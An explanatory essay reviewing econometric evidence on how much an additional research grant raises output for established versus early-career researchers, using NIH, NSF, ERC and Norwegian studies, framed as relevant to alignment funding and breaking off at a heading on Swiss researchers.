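# Who gains most from an additional research grant, and what this suggests about alignment funding for academics

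## What does it mean to gain from an additional grant?

A research grant is money that a government agency, charity or company gives a researcher for a stated project or period of work, usually after other researchers have judged the application. Since at least the 1980s, economists have tried to measure how much grants change what their recipients go on to do. Suppose a funder can give $500,000 either to a professor who already holds several grants or to a new researcher who holds none. The funder wants to know whose work the money would change more. The professor will very probably publish more over the next five years, but that isn't by itself a reason to choose the professor, who would have published more even without the new grant.

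The gain from an additional grant is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Economists call the second the counterfactual. It covers what the researcher would have done, and with what money, had the funder refused the grant, and nobody can observe it. Adam Jaffe's *Evaluating the Performance of Public Research Subsidy Programmes* compares a research programme to a new drug, which is not shown to work just because the patient gets better. Additionality is the part of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant. If a professor would have run the same experiments on university money, additionality is zero, however good the experiments.

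Jaffe (2002), in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*, names two obstacles to measuring the gain from an additional grant. Funders choose proposals they already expect to succeed, and their money may only replace other funding (displacement).

### Output of what?

"Gain" can mean a rise in the researcher's total output, in the researcher's output on the funder's topic, or in the output of the whole field. A grant can raise one of these without raising the others. Suppose a professor would publish 20 papers in five years with or without a cancer grant, but would move five of them from diabetes to cancer if given the grant. The grant would not change the professor's total output, but it would lead to five more papers on cancer and five fewer on diabetes. Whether the world ends up with more cancer research depends on how other laboratories respond.

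Most studies measure total output because it is the easiest to count. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, also tried to measure topic. They studied applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for the F32, a postdoctoral fellowship, and the R01, the standard project grant. For each NIH institute, they calculated the share of its grant-holders' articles that appeared in each journal, then checked whether new winners shifted towards the journals with large shares. F32 winners shifted towards these journals by about 9 per cent compared with similar unsuccessful applicants, though a stricter method gave a smaller estimate that could be due to chance. The journal an article appears in is only a rough indicator of its topic. But for a funder with a narrow purpose, such as one running an alignment call (an open invitation to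 propose research on making AI systems act as intended), output on the topic is probably what matters.

The gain to a whole field is harder still to measure. If a refused applicant would get money from another funder, winning the grant makes little difference to that applicant, but it frees the other funder's money for somebody else. A grant can therefore do nothing for its recipient's output and still enlarge the field, and Jacob and Lefgren warn against reading their small individual effects as proof that NIH money is wasted. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, contrast their own estimates for individuals with work by Azoulay and colleagues (2019) on whole research areas, where $10 million of NIH money led to 2.3 additional private-sector patents. Half the patents linked to NIH funding concerned diseases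 other than the one the grant was for. Counting only the recipient's own papers would miss these patents. The British government's appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), tells officials to look beyond a proposal's target population for much the same reason.

### Why winners publish more than losers

Selection bias is the error of crediting a grant with output that winners would have produced anyway because they were stronger to begin with. Suppose a funder receives 100 applications, fifty from strong researchers who each publish 10 papers every five years and fifty from weaker ones who publish 5. The panel funds the fifty strong researchers, and each grant adds 0.2 papers. Five years later, the winners average 10.2 papers and the losers 5. Comparing these averages would credit each grant with 5.2 papers, 26 times the true figure. This error grows as the panel gets better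 at identifying strong researchers.

Real data can look much like this. Arora and Gambardella (1996), in *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics*, examined 1,473 applications to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) between 1985 and 1990, 414 of which were funded. They scored each applicant's papers by the influence of the journal and divided by the number of authors. In the five years after applying, winners averaged 101 points and losers 51, but the gap already existed in the five years before, when winners averaged 109 and losers 51.

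A lottery among applicants would solve the problem, because winning would be unrelated to talent, but funders almost never hold one. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), written for Britain's main public research funder, found only one, which allocated vouchers to small firms. Researchers instead use three substitutes.

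**Statistical controls.** The usual equation is

Y = α + τF + g(S) + βX + ε

where Y is later output, F is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, S is the reviewers' score, g is a smooth curve, X is a list of traits such as earlier publications, and ε is whatever remains. The coefficient τ is the estimated effect of the grant. It is correct only if S and X between them capture everything that influences both the panel's choice and later output. In the Norwegian data of Adda and colleagues, winners published 3.0 more articles than losers in the second to fourth years after applying. Controls for grade, experience, gender, field, earlier output and year of application cut this to 1.5. Half the apparent effect was selection, in other words, and nobody can say how much of the rest would disappear with a longer list of controls. Jacob and Lefgren treat their own estimates of this kind as an upper bound.

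**Matching or weighting.** The researcher compares each winner with refused applicants who resemble them, or keeps all the refused applicants and gives the similar ones more weight. This again assumes that the visible traits are enough to make the comparison fair. It also requires similar losers, who are hard to find when the panel selects well. Arora and Gambardella sorted male applicants into 40 groups by career stage, review score and institution. Only 16 groups held at least four winners and four losers, because the panel had funded nearly every top-scoring proposal and rejected nearly every poor one. After splitting those groups by past output, they found that winners' output had grown more than losers' in 20 of 32 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only four, even by a lenient test.

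Comparing the growth in winners' and losers' output, rather than its level, removes any fixed difference in talent. Economists call this difference-in-differences, and it assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the grant. The NSF averages show how that assumption can fail. Winners' output fell by about 7 points after the award while losers' stayed level, which, taken at face value, implies that the grant reduced output. A likelier explanation is regression to the mean. People tend to win after an unusually productive period, and then fall back towards their normal rate.

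One check is to pretend the grant arrived earlier than it did and see whether an "effect" appears. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* is a recent paper that uses this check.

That 2026 analysis of NSF awards in education sets the start of each award three years earlier and uses only data from before the real start. The false award has no significant effect on publications or citations in any of four NSF divisions. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that there was no difference. In one division, the margin of error for the effect on average citations ran from about −9 to +6.

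**Regression discontinuity** compares applicants who scored just above a funding cut-off with applicants who scored just below it. Their proposals are of nearly equal quality, but only those above the cut-off are funded, so if later output jumps at the cut-off, the grant is the likely explanation. The method assumes that output would change smoothly with the score if there were no grants, that applicants cannot manipulate their scores to get over the cut-off, and that nothing else changes at the cut-off. The last assumption would fail if, for example, the funder steered applicants who narrowly missed into another scheme.

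Funders sometimes depart from the ranking, so crossing the line raises the chance of a grant without guaranteeing it. The "fuzzy" version of the method allows for this by dividing the jump in output by the jump in the chance of funding. If output jumps by half a paper and the chance of funding by 25 percentage points, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 papers. Dividing also magnifies noise, so these estimates often have wide margins of error.

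### Whom the estimate describes

Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above the funding cut-off with those who scored just below it, so strictly its results hold only for these marginal applicants. An applicant whom every panel would fund has no close match among the rejected applicants. The results suit a funder deciding whether to make a few more or a few fewer awards, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if the funder closed the programme.

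Resubmission narrows the group further. Jacob and Lefgren found that 24 per cent of R01 applicants who missed the cut-off later won funding for the same proposal. Researchers who would win on resubmission contribute nothing to the comparison, because missing the cut-off does not change whether they eventually get the grant.

The measured gain from a grant also depends on how much money refused applicants find elsewhere. Suppose every $100,000 of research money yields one paper, a winner receives $500,000, and each refused applicant raises $400,000 from other funders. The grant pays for five papers, but the winner publishes only one more than a refused applicant. That difference correctly measures how much the grant added to that researcher's output, but it understates what $500,000 of research money produces by a factor of five.

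Adda and colleagues chose Norway partly for this reason. The Research Council there is the main funder in every discipline, and applicants have few alternatives. Their preferred estimate is that a grant leads to 5.1 extra articles, compared with an average of 9.1 articles among unfunded applicants. But when they also control for the year of application, the estimate drops to 1.2, and they can no longer distinguish it from zero. The Norwegian evidence therefore supports the displacement explanation less strongly than the 5.1 estimate alone would.

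### Papers, percentages and dollars

Even when we know what would have happened without the grant, we can express the gain in more than one way. The figures below are invented and cover five years.

| | Papers without grant | Papers with grant | Cost of grant | Extra papers | Percentage gain | Extra papers per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 20 | 23 | $500,000 | 3 | 15% | 0.6 |
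| New researcher | 4 | 6 | $200,000 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |

The professor gains more papers, but the new researcher gains more per dollar and in percentage terms. If the new researcher's grant cost $400,000 instead, the professor would also lead per dollar (0.6 against 0.5), while the percentages would stay the same. If both grants cost the same, ranking by papers per dollar gives the same order as ranking by papers. So the funder with $500,000 should pay little attention to percentages if it wants papers, because almost any gain looks large as a percentage of a small starting number.

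Jacob and Lefgren estimate that the NIH's F32 fellowship and R01 grant each add about one paper over five years, an increase of 20 per cent for the fellows and 7 per cent for the R01 applicants. But an R01 costs far more. The average in their sample was $1.7 million, while a fellowship in 2003 paid a stipend of $35,000 to $50,000 a year for up to three years, plus a payment to the host institution.

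Some studies instead report an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a one per cent change in funding. Multiplying the elasticity by current output and dividing by current funding gives output per extra dollar. Arora and Gambardella estimate an elasticity of 0.73 for funded economists in the first years after the PhD. These economists' grants averaged $69,000, and their later output averaged 122 points. Another $10,000 is 14.5 per cent more funding, which implies about 10.6 per cent more output, or 13 points, roughly one single-authored article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. Two researchers with the same elasticity can differ widely in output per extra dollar if one has a much larger grant.

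### Career stage is not the same as existing money

The professor in the opening example is further along in their career than the new researcher and also has more funding. The two usually go together. Winning grants early tends to raise the chance of winning them later, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. But a professor can lose every grant, and some postdoctoral researchers work in well-funded labs. An otherwise unfunded researcher, meaning one with no other grant that could pay for the work, can be at any career stage.

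The two traits suggest different reasons for a large gain. Existing funding matters if each further dollar adds less than the one before (diminishing marginal returns). Career stage might matter even at equal funding, for instance because a first grant keeps someone in research. Sorting researchers by age alone cannot separate these explanations, and Arora and Gambardella had no data on their applicants' funding from outside the NSF.

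Studies also disagree on who counts as early-career. Jacob and Lefgren divide NIH R01 applicants at age 45. In their NSF study, Arora and Gambardella group researchers by years since the PhD, and in their Norwegian study, Adda and colleagues group them by whether ten years have passed since their first publication. A 46-year-old who finished a PhD and first published at 38 would be in the older group in the NIH study, a middle group in the NSF study and the less experienced group in the Norwegian one. "Established researcher" generally means a principal investigator (PI, the person who leads a funded project) with a record of publications and grants, but studies have to approximate that with age, years since the PhD or earlier funding.

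Selection bias can also vary with career stage. Ability is easier to judge from a long publication record than from a short one, so controlling for past output removes more of the bias among senior applicants than among junior ones. Arora and Gambardella concede that this might partly explain why they find a larger effect for young economists.

### What papers and citations leave out

Nearly all of these estimates use counts of papers and citations, largely because those counts are available in databases. They are nearly useless for measuring the output of a whole field. Arora and Gambardella point out that if a discipline's journals have room for 100 papers a year, they will publish 100 papers however funders divide the money.

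For individuals the counts work better, but the choice of weights matters a lot. In the NSF study, a sole-authored article is worth 100 points in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, 2.29 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, and 1 in any journal outside the top 50. Citations are also noisy. The preferred Norwegian estimate for citation-weighted publications is a gain of 303, with a standard error of 174.

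Measuring output too early can bias the comparison between junior and senior researchers. Adda and colleagues count output only from the second to the fourth year after application, and they note that grants to less experienced researchers may more often pay for training, which would show up in papers later. Frontier Economics notes that many projects fail while a few succeed hugely, so a short-run average may also mislead. Jacob and Lefgren reduce every publication and citation count above the 99th percentile to the 99th percentile, to limit the effect of extreme values, some of which come from confusing authors with similar names. This is a sensible and standard precaution, but if a grant's main value lay in a small chance of an extraordinary run of work, the estimate would miss part of that value. The National Academies in the United States advise against using any research metric in isolation.

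## How much does one more grant add for an established researcher?

R01 grants make up most of the NIH's budget for research support, and most applicants have had NIH funding before. R01 applicants are therefore a natural group for studying what one more grant adds for an established researcher. Jacob and Lefgren estimate a gain of about one paper in five years, a surprisingly small return on $1.7 million. Money may make little difference to these researchers, or those the NIH turned down may have found funding elsewhere.

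### How the R01 study worked

NIH reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 5, and the agency averages the scores and multiplies by 100. Each institute, or often a unit inside it, then funds applications from the best score downwards until the money runs out. Nobody knows the cut-off in advance, because it depends on the budget and on who else applies. Jacob and Lefgren worked out each cut-off and measured how far each application's score was from it. They had dozens of cut-offs, so it is unlikely that anything else important also changed at every one.

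Jacob and Lefgren started with every R01 application between 1980 and 2000. They dropped 18,832 applications that reviewers had judged too weak to score. They also dropped more than half of the rest because the applicants had common surnames, and people could be matched to papers only by surname and initial. They excluded institutes and years in which the awards strayed too far from the ranking as well. This left 54,742 applications from 18,135 researchers, or about three each.

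Jacob and Lefgren also left out applications that answered a targeted call, in which the NIH asks for proposals on a subject it has named. This exclusion matters to any funder that chooses the topic itself. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found signs that these calls attract more productive scientists, so the people missing from the R01 sample may differ from the people in it.

Not all the applicants were established, either. Their average age was 46 and they had published about 16 papers in the previous five years, but in 22 per cent of cases they had held no NIH money during that time. Ages also varied enough (the standard deviation was eight years) that many applicants must have been in their thirties. The headline estimate combines all of them, although simpler regressions split at age 45 suggest that younger applicants gain somewhat more. The study also counts applications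 rather than people, so somebody who applied six times has six times the weight of somebody who applied once.

Refused applicants published an average of 14.5 papers in the five years after applying, and winners published 2.58 more. The gap shrank to 1.61 when Jacob and Lefgren controlled for the review score, the institute and the year. It fell to 1.42 when they added age, degree, department and other personal details, and to 1.18, less than half of the original gap, when they added earlier publications and funding.

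To deal with whatever the controls miss, they used the cut-off as an instrument, meaning something that affects a researcher's output only by changing their chance of getting a grant. Landing just on the right side of the cut-off raised the chance of eventually getting the grant by 16 percentage points. The increase is fairly modest because many strong applicants who missed the cut-off reapplied and won. Using this method, they estimate that the grant led to 0.85 extra papers in five years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.07 to 2.77.

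The interval matters more than the estimate because it includes both zero and a gain of 19 per cent on the average of 14.5. The study therefore gives good evidence that an R01 doesn't transform a marginal applicant's output, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect. The estimated gain in citations is 38, on an average of 485, with a standard error of 62. The only hint of a larger effect is a 22 per cent gain in papers on which the applicant was first author, which is only just significant by the loosest conventional standard.

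These figures come from the 2007 working paper. Jacob and Lefgren's 2011 article in the *Journal of Public Economics* leaves out the postdoctoral fellowships and reports the same R01 result in round numbers.

### Weaker records among the winners

Jacob and Lefgren checked their method on the years before each application and found signs of a problem for the R01 but not for the F32 fellowships. Researchers who won an R01 because they scored just inside the cut-off had published about 5.5 fewer papers in the previous ten years than comparable applicants who missed (the average was about 25). They had also received about $300,000 less from the NIH. The differences across all 24 traits tested could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17), but the differences in past output and funding alone probably aren't (p = 0.015).

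If winners near the cut-off were weaker to begin with, the method will understate what the grant did for them. Jacob and Lefgren's main estimate controls for earlier papers and funding, which should remove part of this bias. Without those controls and the ones for personal details, the estimate is −2.30 papers instead of 0.85. When a cut-off works like a lottery, controls make the estimate more precise without changing it much. Here they changed it by more than three papers, several times the main estimate, and they cannot correct for any weakness that the records don't show.

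Jacob and Lefgren treat the cut-off estimate of 0.85 as a lower bound and the regression estimate of 1.18 as an upper bound. This is a reasonable way to think about bias, but it understates the uncertainty, because each estimate also has a margin of error and the one around 0.85 is wide. Regression also does not always overstate the effect. In Norway, Adda and colleagues found a cut-off estimate more than three times their regression estimate.

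The result also depends a little on the shape of the curve used to relate scores to later output. A straight line gives −0.26 papers and a fourth-order polynomial gives 1.49. The most flexible version, with a separate curve on each side of the cut-off, gives 1.12, but with a margin of error of nearly seven papers either way. None of these estimates shows a statistically significant gain. The finding of a small effect is therefore reasonably robust for papers but less so for citations, where the estimates range from a loss of 161 with the straight line to a gain of 283 with the separate curves.

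Resubmission may also lower the estimate. Some applicants left in the comparison never reapplied, perhaps because they already had other funding, and such people would have gained less from the grant than most.

### Does money do little, or do refused applicants find other money?

Let G be the size of the grant, d the share of it that only replaces money the researcher would have found elsewhere, and p the number of papers that each extra dollar of research money buys. Then

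gain in papers = p × (1 − d) × G

For the R01, G is $1.7 million and the estimated gain is 0.85. If d is zero, each extra paper costs $2 million of research money, and extra money adds very little to output at the margin. If d is 0.9, the winner ends up with only $170,000 more than a refused applicant, and each extra paper costs $200,000. The result fits both values of d equally well. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how much money the refused applicants raised in total, and Jacob and Lefgren did not have that figure.

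They did show when displacement should be close to complete. Their model has many funders and many researchers, and each further dollar a researcher gets adds less than the one before. Everyone knows each researcher's ability and funding, and all the funders want to put money where it will produce the most. If one funder turns down a good researcher, an extra dollar would produce more there than elsewhere, so another funder steps in. The model breaks down when a funder cares about a subject that others ignore, or knows something about an applicant that others don't. Refused applicants then can't get the money elsewhere, so winning the grant makes a real difference.

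Jacob and Lefgren looked for displacement in two places. One was the NSF, which also funds some biological and social research. Winning an R01 reduced a researcher's later NSF funding by about $22,000, just over 1 per cent of the average R01. (The text of the working paper dates this fall to the first five years after the application, but its table labels it years six to ten.) They call the displacement small and point out that the NSF is only one of many possible funders. But their table shows that unsuccessful applicants received only about $33,000 each from the NSF on average, or about 2 per cent of an R01, so this test could not have found much displacement even if winners had given up all their NSF funding. The $22,000 fall is about two-thirds of that average, although winners near the cut-off may already have had less NSF money before they applied.

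Jacob and Lefgren also checked the acknowledgements in published papers. They drew 500 researchers at random from the applicants to three large NIH institutes and looked up two papers by each, published three to five years after the application. Of the papers they could find, 83 per cent listed some funding, and the average paper listed 2.45 sources. Scientists in expensive fields often need several grants at once, according to *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*. Winners' papers were 18 percentage points more likely to mention NIH money, but refused applicants' papers were just as likely to list at least one funder, and the number of funders did not differ significantly.

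Jacob and Lefgren conclude that co-authors, smaller funders and universities insure researchers against losing any single grant, at least for their best projects. On this view, a refused applicant loses only the marginal project that no funded colleague wanted to join. This is plausible, because 57 per cent of papers by applicants refused an R01 still acknowledged the NIH. These applicants evidently still had access to NIH money, either their own or a colleague's.

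Still, the acknowledgements are limited evidence, because the sample omits research that never happened for lack of money. Jacob and Lefgren note that over 80 per cent of applicants published at least two papers in the period, so few researchers dropped out of the comparison, but we can't tell from this how many projects did. The acknowledgements also list funders rather than amounts, so a $5,000 departmental award counts the same as an R01. If refused applicants had replaced the lost grant with money from outside the NIH, their papers should mention other funders more often than winners' papers do. They do, by 4 percentage points, but the standard error is 5, so there could have been modest substitution or none.

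Other evidence suggests that a second grant protects a laboratory when its funding is interrupted. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of laboratories whose NIH money stopped for more than 30 days before renewal. The gap had no effect on staff employment in laboratories that held another NIH grant. This finding concerns employment rather than output, but a laboratory that kept all its staff probably didn't lose many papers.

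One of Jacob and Lefgren's results seems to count against displacement. By the cut-off method, R01 winners received $649,000 more from the NIH in years six to ten than comparable applicants who lost. If the losing applicants had quickly caught up, no such gap should remain, so perhaps winners did have more money and it led to few papers. But the estimate falls to about $6,000 when a straight line is used instead of a curve, which makes it a weak basis for rejecting displacement. Both explanations could also be true, since a researcher with several grants is well placed to replace one of them and may also have little use for another.

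### Cut-off studies outside the United States

If displacement explains the R01 result, grants should have larger effects in countries where refused applicants have fewer other sources of funding. Later studies applied the same method to other funders. IZA's *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023) summarises research by Ghirelli, Havari, Meroni and Verzillo on the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers across Europe. Its Starting Grants go to researchers in the early years after the PhD, and its Advanced Grants go to established researchers. Adda and colleagues review a Chilean study by Benavente and colleagues (2012) and a Dutch study by Lanser and colleagues (2013) alongside their own results for Norway.

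| Funder | Sample | Effect at the cut-off | Differences by type of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | All applicants from 2007 to 2013, with publications up to nine years after the award | No significant gain in productivity overall | A significant gain only for Starting Grants in physics |
| Research Council of Norway | 13,474 applications from 6,665 researchers | 5.1 more articles in years two to four, on an average of 9.1 | Larger gains in programmes open to every topic |
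| Chile's national research fund | Applicants to the fund | More publications, but not better ones | None reported |
| Dutch Technology Foundation | Applicants for application-oriented research grants | Depends on the programme | No effect in the open programme, a significant gain from thematic calls |

Only the Norwegian row includes an effect size, and that estimate is too sensitive to the choice of controls to give the displacement theory more than mild support. The summaries of the other three studies give only the direction of the effect and whether it was significant, so they don't show whether a European or Chilean grant adds more than an R01. An insignificant result could mean that the effect is close to zero or that it is large but imprecisely estimated. For the ERC, IZA says that the estimates near the cut-off were positive where there was any effect, so noise could plausibly explain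 the lack of significance.

The exception for physics may be noise. The summary lists at least six fields and two types of grant, so there were probably a dozen or more comparisons. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 46 per cent.

In the ERC study, Ghirelli and her colleagues also compared how winners' and losers' output changed over time, including applicants far from the funding cut-off. In this comparison, both Starting and Advanced Grants appeared to raise productivity. The gains came from the winners whom the panels had ranked highest, while those near the bottom of the funded list showed no significant gain. The R01 result, and every other result based on applicants near a cut-off, may therefore miss the researchers whom a grant helps most.

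That would count against the idea that the strongest researchers need the money least. But panels are supposed to pick people whose work is becoming more successful, and the gap between them and the rejected applicants would grow with or without a grant. The comparison over time cannot separate this growth from the effect of the grant. Ghirelli and her colleagues also found that winning an ERC grant raised the chance of winning other EU grants, even for applicants near the cut-off. Some of the apparent long-run effect of one grant may therefore be the effect of several.

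Evidence from Norway and the Netherlands conflicts on which type of grant has the larger effect. In Norway, programmes that were open to all topics and chose mainly on excellence had a larger effect than other programmes, more than twice as large when articles are weighted by the journal's influence. In the Netherlands, open competition had no detectable effect, but calls on a set theme did. The Dutch funder supported applied research on a budget of about €80 million a year, while Norway's covers every discipline, so the two may not be comparable. Neither result supports a general rule about whether targeted funding works.

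Marginal grants seem to differ from typical ones. In 2009, a stimulus law unexpectedly increased the NIH's budget, and the agency funded projects it would otherwise have turned away. *Project Selection in NIH* compares these with projects funded from the regular budget in the same era. The regular projects produced more papers on average, their papers had more impact, and they were more likely to yield articles of the very highest impact. This comparison measures what the projects produced, not what the grants added, but it does suggest that the NIH's reviewers could tell better proposals from worse ones. If so, results for proposals near the funding cut-off should not be generalized to everyone.

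However, weak-looking grants can matter in ways that a count of the recipient's papers misses. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes research with Azoulay, Li and Sampat on the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. The patents on fourteen drugs approved this century directly acknowledge support from those grants, and more than half of the drugs studied have patents that cite at least one paper the grants funded. A drug may not depend on a paper its patent cites, and another funder might have paid for the same work. But if even one of the fourteen drugs would not otherwise exist, an average gain of 0.85 papers is a poor measure of what the grants achieved.

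### A much larger estimate for US social scientists

*Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (Ding and Bu, 2024), a study of American academics, reports a much larger gain than the R01 result. It covers 9,501 principal investigators who won grants from the NSF's directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences between 2000 and 2019. An ordinary regression gives 0.689 extra articles for researchers with funding, and an estimate using three instrumental variables gives 2.816. Citations per article also rise, but journal prestige does not rise significantly.

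Ding and Bu compare researchers in the five years from the start of an award with researchers in other years. Everyone in the sample won a grant at some point, so the comparison tells us something about timing but doesn't compare winners with refused applicants. This difference seems to show in their figures, where researchers with stronger earlier output were less likely to be in a funded period. One would expect the opposite when panels choose between applicants.

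The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Researchers in the data average 1.22 articles, which must be a yearly figure, since the sample contains 359,814 publications over 25 years. An extra 2.8 articles a year would be 14 over five years, from a grant typically worth about $105,000. That is roughly sixteen times the R01 gain for a sixteenth of the money. Social science research costs less than biomedical research, but surely not that much less. Ding and Bu also describe the 0.689 as a rise of 68.9 per cent but the 2.816 as a number of articles, although both come from the same scale.

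Everything then depends on the instruments, each of which has to affect output only through the grant.

The political position instrument marks researchers who had held a senior or advisory role at the NSF, or had been elected to the American Philosophical Society or the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These researchers do receive more funding on average, but learned societies elect social scientists largely for their scholarship, so membership is itself a sign of high output. Ding and Bu reply that election also reflects political capital, and mention that George Washington and Barack Obama were members of the Philosophical Society, but this shows only that the society also elects politicians. They also found no significant differences in their estimates across levels of political capital, but only a few hundred researchers held any of these positions.

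Ding and Bu use as an instrument the number of grants that researchers at the same university had won on the same topic. They suppose that people imitate successful colleagues when they apply. No doubt some do, but a department with many grants in a subject will also have better equipment, stronger recruits and more potential co-authors, all of which raise output directly.

The NSF holds training days at universities to explain how to apply for grants. Ding and Bu expected these to help, but each one was associated with a fall of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of funding. They suggest that the training may lead academics to focus too much on the mechanics of applying. They also say that the NSF tends to choose universities with a weak funding history. This explanation is much simpler, but it is a problem for the study because such universities probably differ in research output too.

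As Ding and Bu report, the instruments pass the usual statistical tests: they predict funding strongly and broadly agree with one another. But the three instruments would also agree if they all picked out productive people or productive places, and they would then all be wrong in the same direction. In their remaining check, Ding and Bu split the funded researchers at random into two groups, do the same with the unfunded, and look for false effects between the halves. A random split balances the groups whether or not the instruments are sound, so this check was very unlikely to fail.

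This doesn't prove that NSF grants do little for social scientists. Jacob and Lefgren ran a separate regression on R01 applicants from social science departments and found a gain of 0.21 papers over five years, with a standard error of 0.16, after dividing each paper by its number of authors. Their estimate is imprecise and concerns social scientists who work on health, but it is a better guide than the figure of 2.8 articles a year because they compared funded applicants with rejected ones and controlled for review scores.

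## Do early-career researchers gain more?

Much of the case for favouring younger researchers goes back to a study of economists by Arora and Gambardella. They examined 1,473 NSF applications from people at every career stage, so they could use the same method to estimate a grant's effect at each stage. Winners published about twice as much as losers both before and after the award, so the raw gap doesn't measure the grants' effect.

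### Economists at four stages of a career

Arora and Gambardella grouped the applicants by years since the PhD and estimated how much less the winners would have published without the award, controlling for earlier output, sex, type of institution and a few other traits. For the most junior group, the coefficient on losing is −0.47 in logarithms, so a junior winner would have produced 62.5 per cent as much without the grant (e^−0.47 = 0.625). Junior winners averaged 122.3 points on the journal-weighted measure, so the loss is about 46 points, or roughly two single-authored papers in the *Journal of Economic Theory*.

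| Years since PhD | Winners' average output (points) | Points lost without the grant | Loss as a share of output | Elasticity of output to grant size (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 122.3 | 46 | 38% | 0.73 (0.22) |
| 6 to 10 | 107.7 | 31 | 29% | 0.05 (0.19) |
| 11 to 15 | 84.2 | 19 | 22% | −0.08 (0.22) |
| 16 or more | 93.6 | 5.5 | 6% | 0.19 (0.15) |

The loss falls steadily with seniority and is too small to distinguish from zero for the most senior group. Judging by the standard errors, a gap as large as the one between the youngest and oldest groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The differences between neighbouring groups could easily be noise.

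The elasticities in the last column measure only how much more a winner publishes with a larger grant. Another $10,000 adds about 13 points for the youngest group, almost nothing for the two middle groups, and about 2 points (0.19 × 93.6 ÷ 9.8) for the most senior group, whose grants averaged $98,000. The value of an extra dollar therefore doesn't decline smoothly with age, although the small rise for the most senior group may be chance.

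The figures for junior researchers are hard to reconcile. An average grant of $69,000 adds 46 points, or 6.7 points per $10,000, yet a further $10,000 seems to add 13. If the first dollars are the most useful, further dollars should add less than the average. Perhaps very small grants achieve little, but it seems likelier that the NSF gave larger grants to young economists who would have published more anyway. The amount junior winners requested predicts their later output at least as well as the amount they received (an elasticity of 0.86 against 0.73), even though requesting money doesn't itself produce papers. However, the two amounts were closely correlated for juniors, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

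More basically, the regression used to estimate what winners would have lost omits the reviewers' score. Earlier output has to serve as a proxy for everything that made the NSF prefer one applicant to another, and it is the weakest proxy for juniors. Among them, 1 per cent more output before the application is associated with 0.32 per cent more afterwards, compared with 0.64 to 0.72 per cent in the older groups. If reviewers could spot a promising young economist from the proposal, the estimated effect of the grant includes the effect of that promise. Arora and Gambardella also suspect that only "stars" apply to the NSF early in their careers, in which case the results may not hold for ordinary young economists.

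Their comparison of small matched groups does take the score into account, and it shows no clear advantage for younger applicants. Of the four comparisons in which winners' output grew significantly more than losers', one involved the most junior applicants and two the most senior. Some of these groups had only a handful of people, so this is weak evidence against an age effect. In the version published in 2005, Arora and Gambardella still conclude that a grant's effect is modest except among junior scholars.

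### A fellowship compared with a project grant

The NIH's F32 fellowship gives stronger evidence that young researchers gain something. Jacob and Lefgren studied 13,462 applications from 12,189 people who had just finished their doctoral training. Few rejected applicants reapplied, so meeting the cut-off raised the chance of getting a fellowship by 34 percentage points, twice the increase for the R01. By this method, they estimate that a fellowship led to 0.86 extra papers in five years. This is a statistically significant gain of 19 per cent over the 4.56 papers that rejected applicants published on average.

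Selection bias also seems to be a smaller problem here than for the R01. Winners published 0.83 more papers than losers before any adjustment, and 0.67 more after Jacob and Lefgren controlled for the score and personal details. The estimated gain in citations was 23, on an average of 200, and could be due to chance. In years six to ten, fellows published an estimated 1.2 more papers than they would have without the fellowship, though this estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard.

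The fellowship seems to help researchers who publish little as well as those who publish a lot. It raised the chance of publishing anything in five years by 11 per cent, and the chance of publishing five or more papers by 23 per cent.

In absolute terms, the fellowship adds almost exactly as many papers as the R01, at a far lower cost. Three years of stipend at $50,000 a year comes to $150,000, so each extra paper costs about $174,000, plus whatever the NIH pays the host institution. An extra paper from the R01 costs $2 million. The R01 estimate is imprecise, but even if the grant adds 2.77 papers, the top of the confidence interval, each costs $614,000, more than three times the fellowship's cost per paper.

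Fellows usually work in a laboratory sustained by an established researcher's grants. The stipend pays the fellow, and the laboratory pays for equipment, materials and technicians. Turning R01s into fellowships therefore wouldn't necessarily get the NIH eleven times as many papers, and if it stopped funding the laboratories, fellows would soon have nowhere to work. Suppose a fellow also uses $100,000 a year of laboratory money that could have gone to something else. The three years then cost $450,000 and each extra paper costs $523,000, which is close to the most favourable figure for the R01. The supervisor is often a co-author too, so the same paper can count both as the fellow's gain and as part of the return on the supervisor's grant.

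Displacement also occurs among fellows, since many rejected applicants can find a postdoctoral job on somebody else's grant. Jacob and Lefgren think the fellowship programme as a whole has a much larger effect than 0.86 papers per fellow, because it increases the number of training places.

Within the R01 programme, ordinary regressions show a somewhat larger gain for applicants under 45. This difference may be due to chance, because Jacob and Lefgren also divided their sample by other traits, and a study that makes enough such comparisons will find some difference. Ordinary regression is also more open to selection bias than the cut-off method. And many R01 applicants in their early forties already run a laboratory, so a larger gain for them would be weak evidence about people just out of a PhD.

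### Swiss researchers under 45 and over 65

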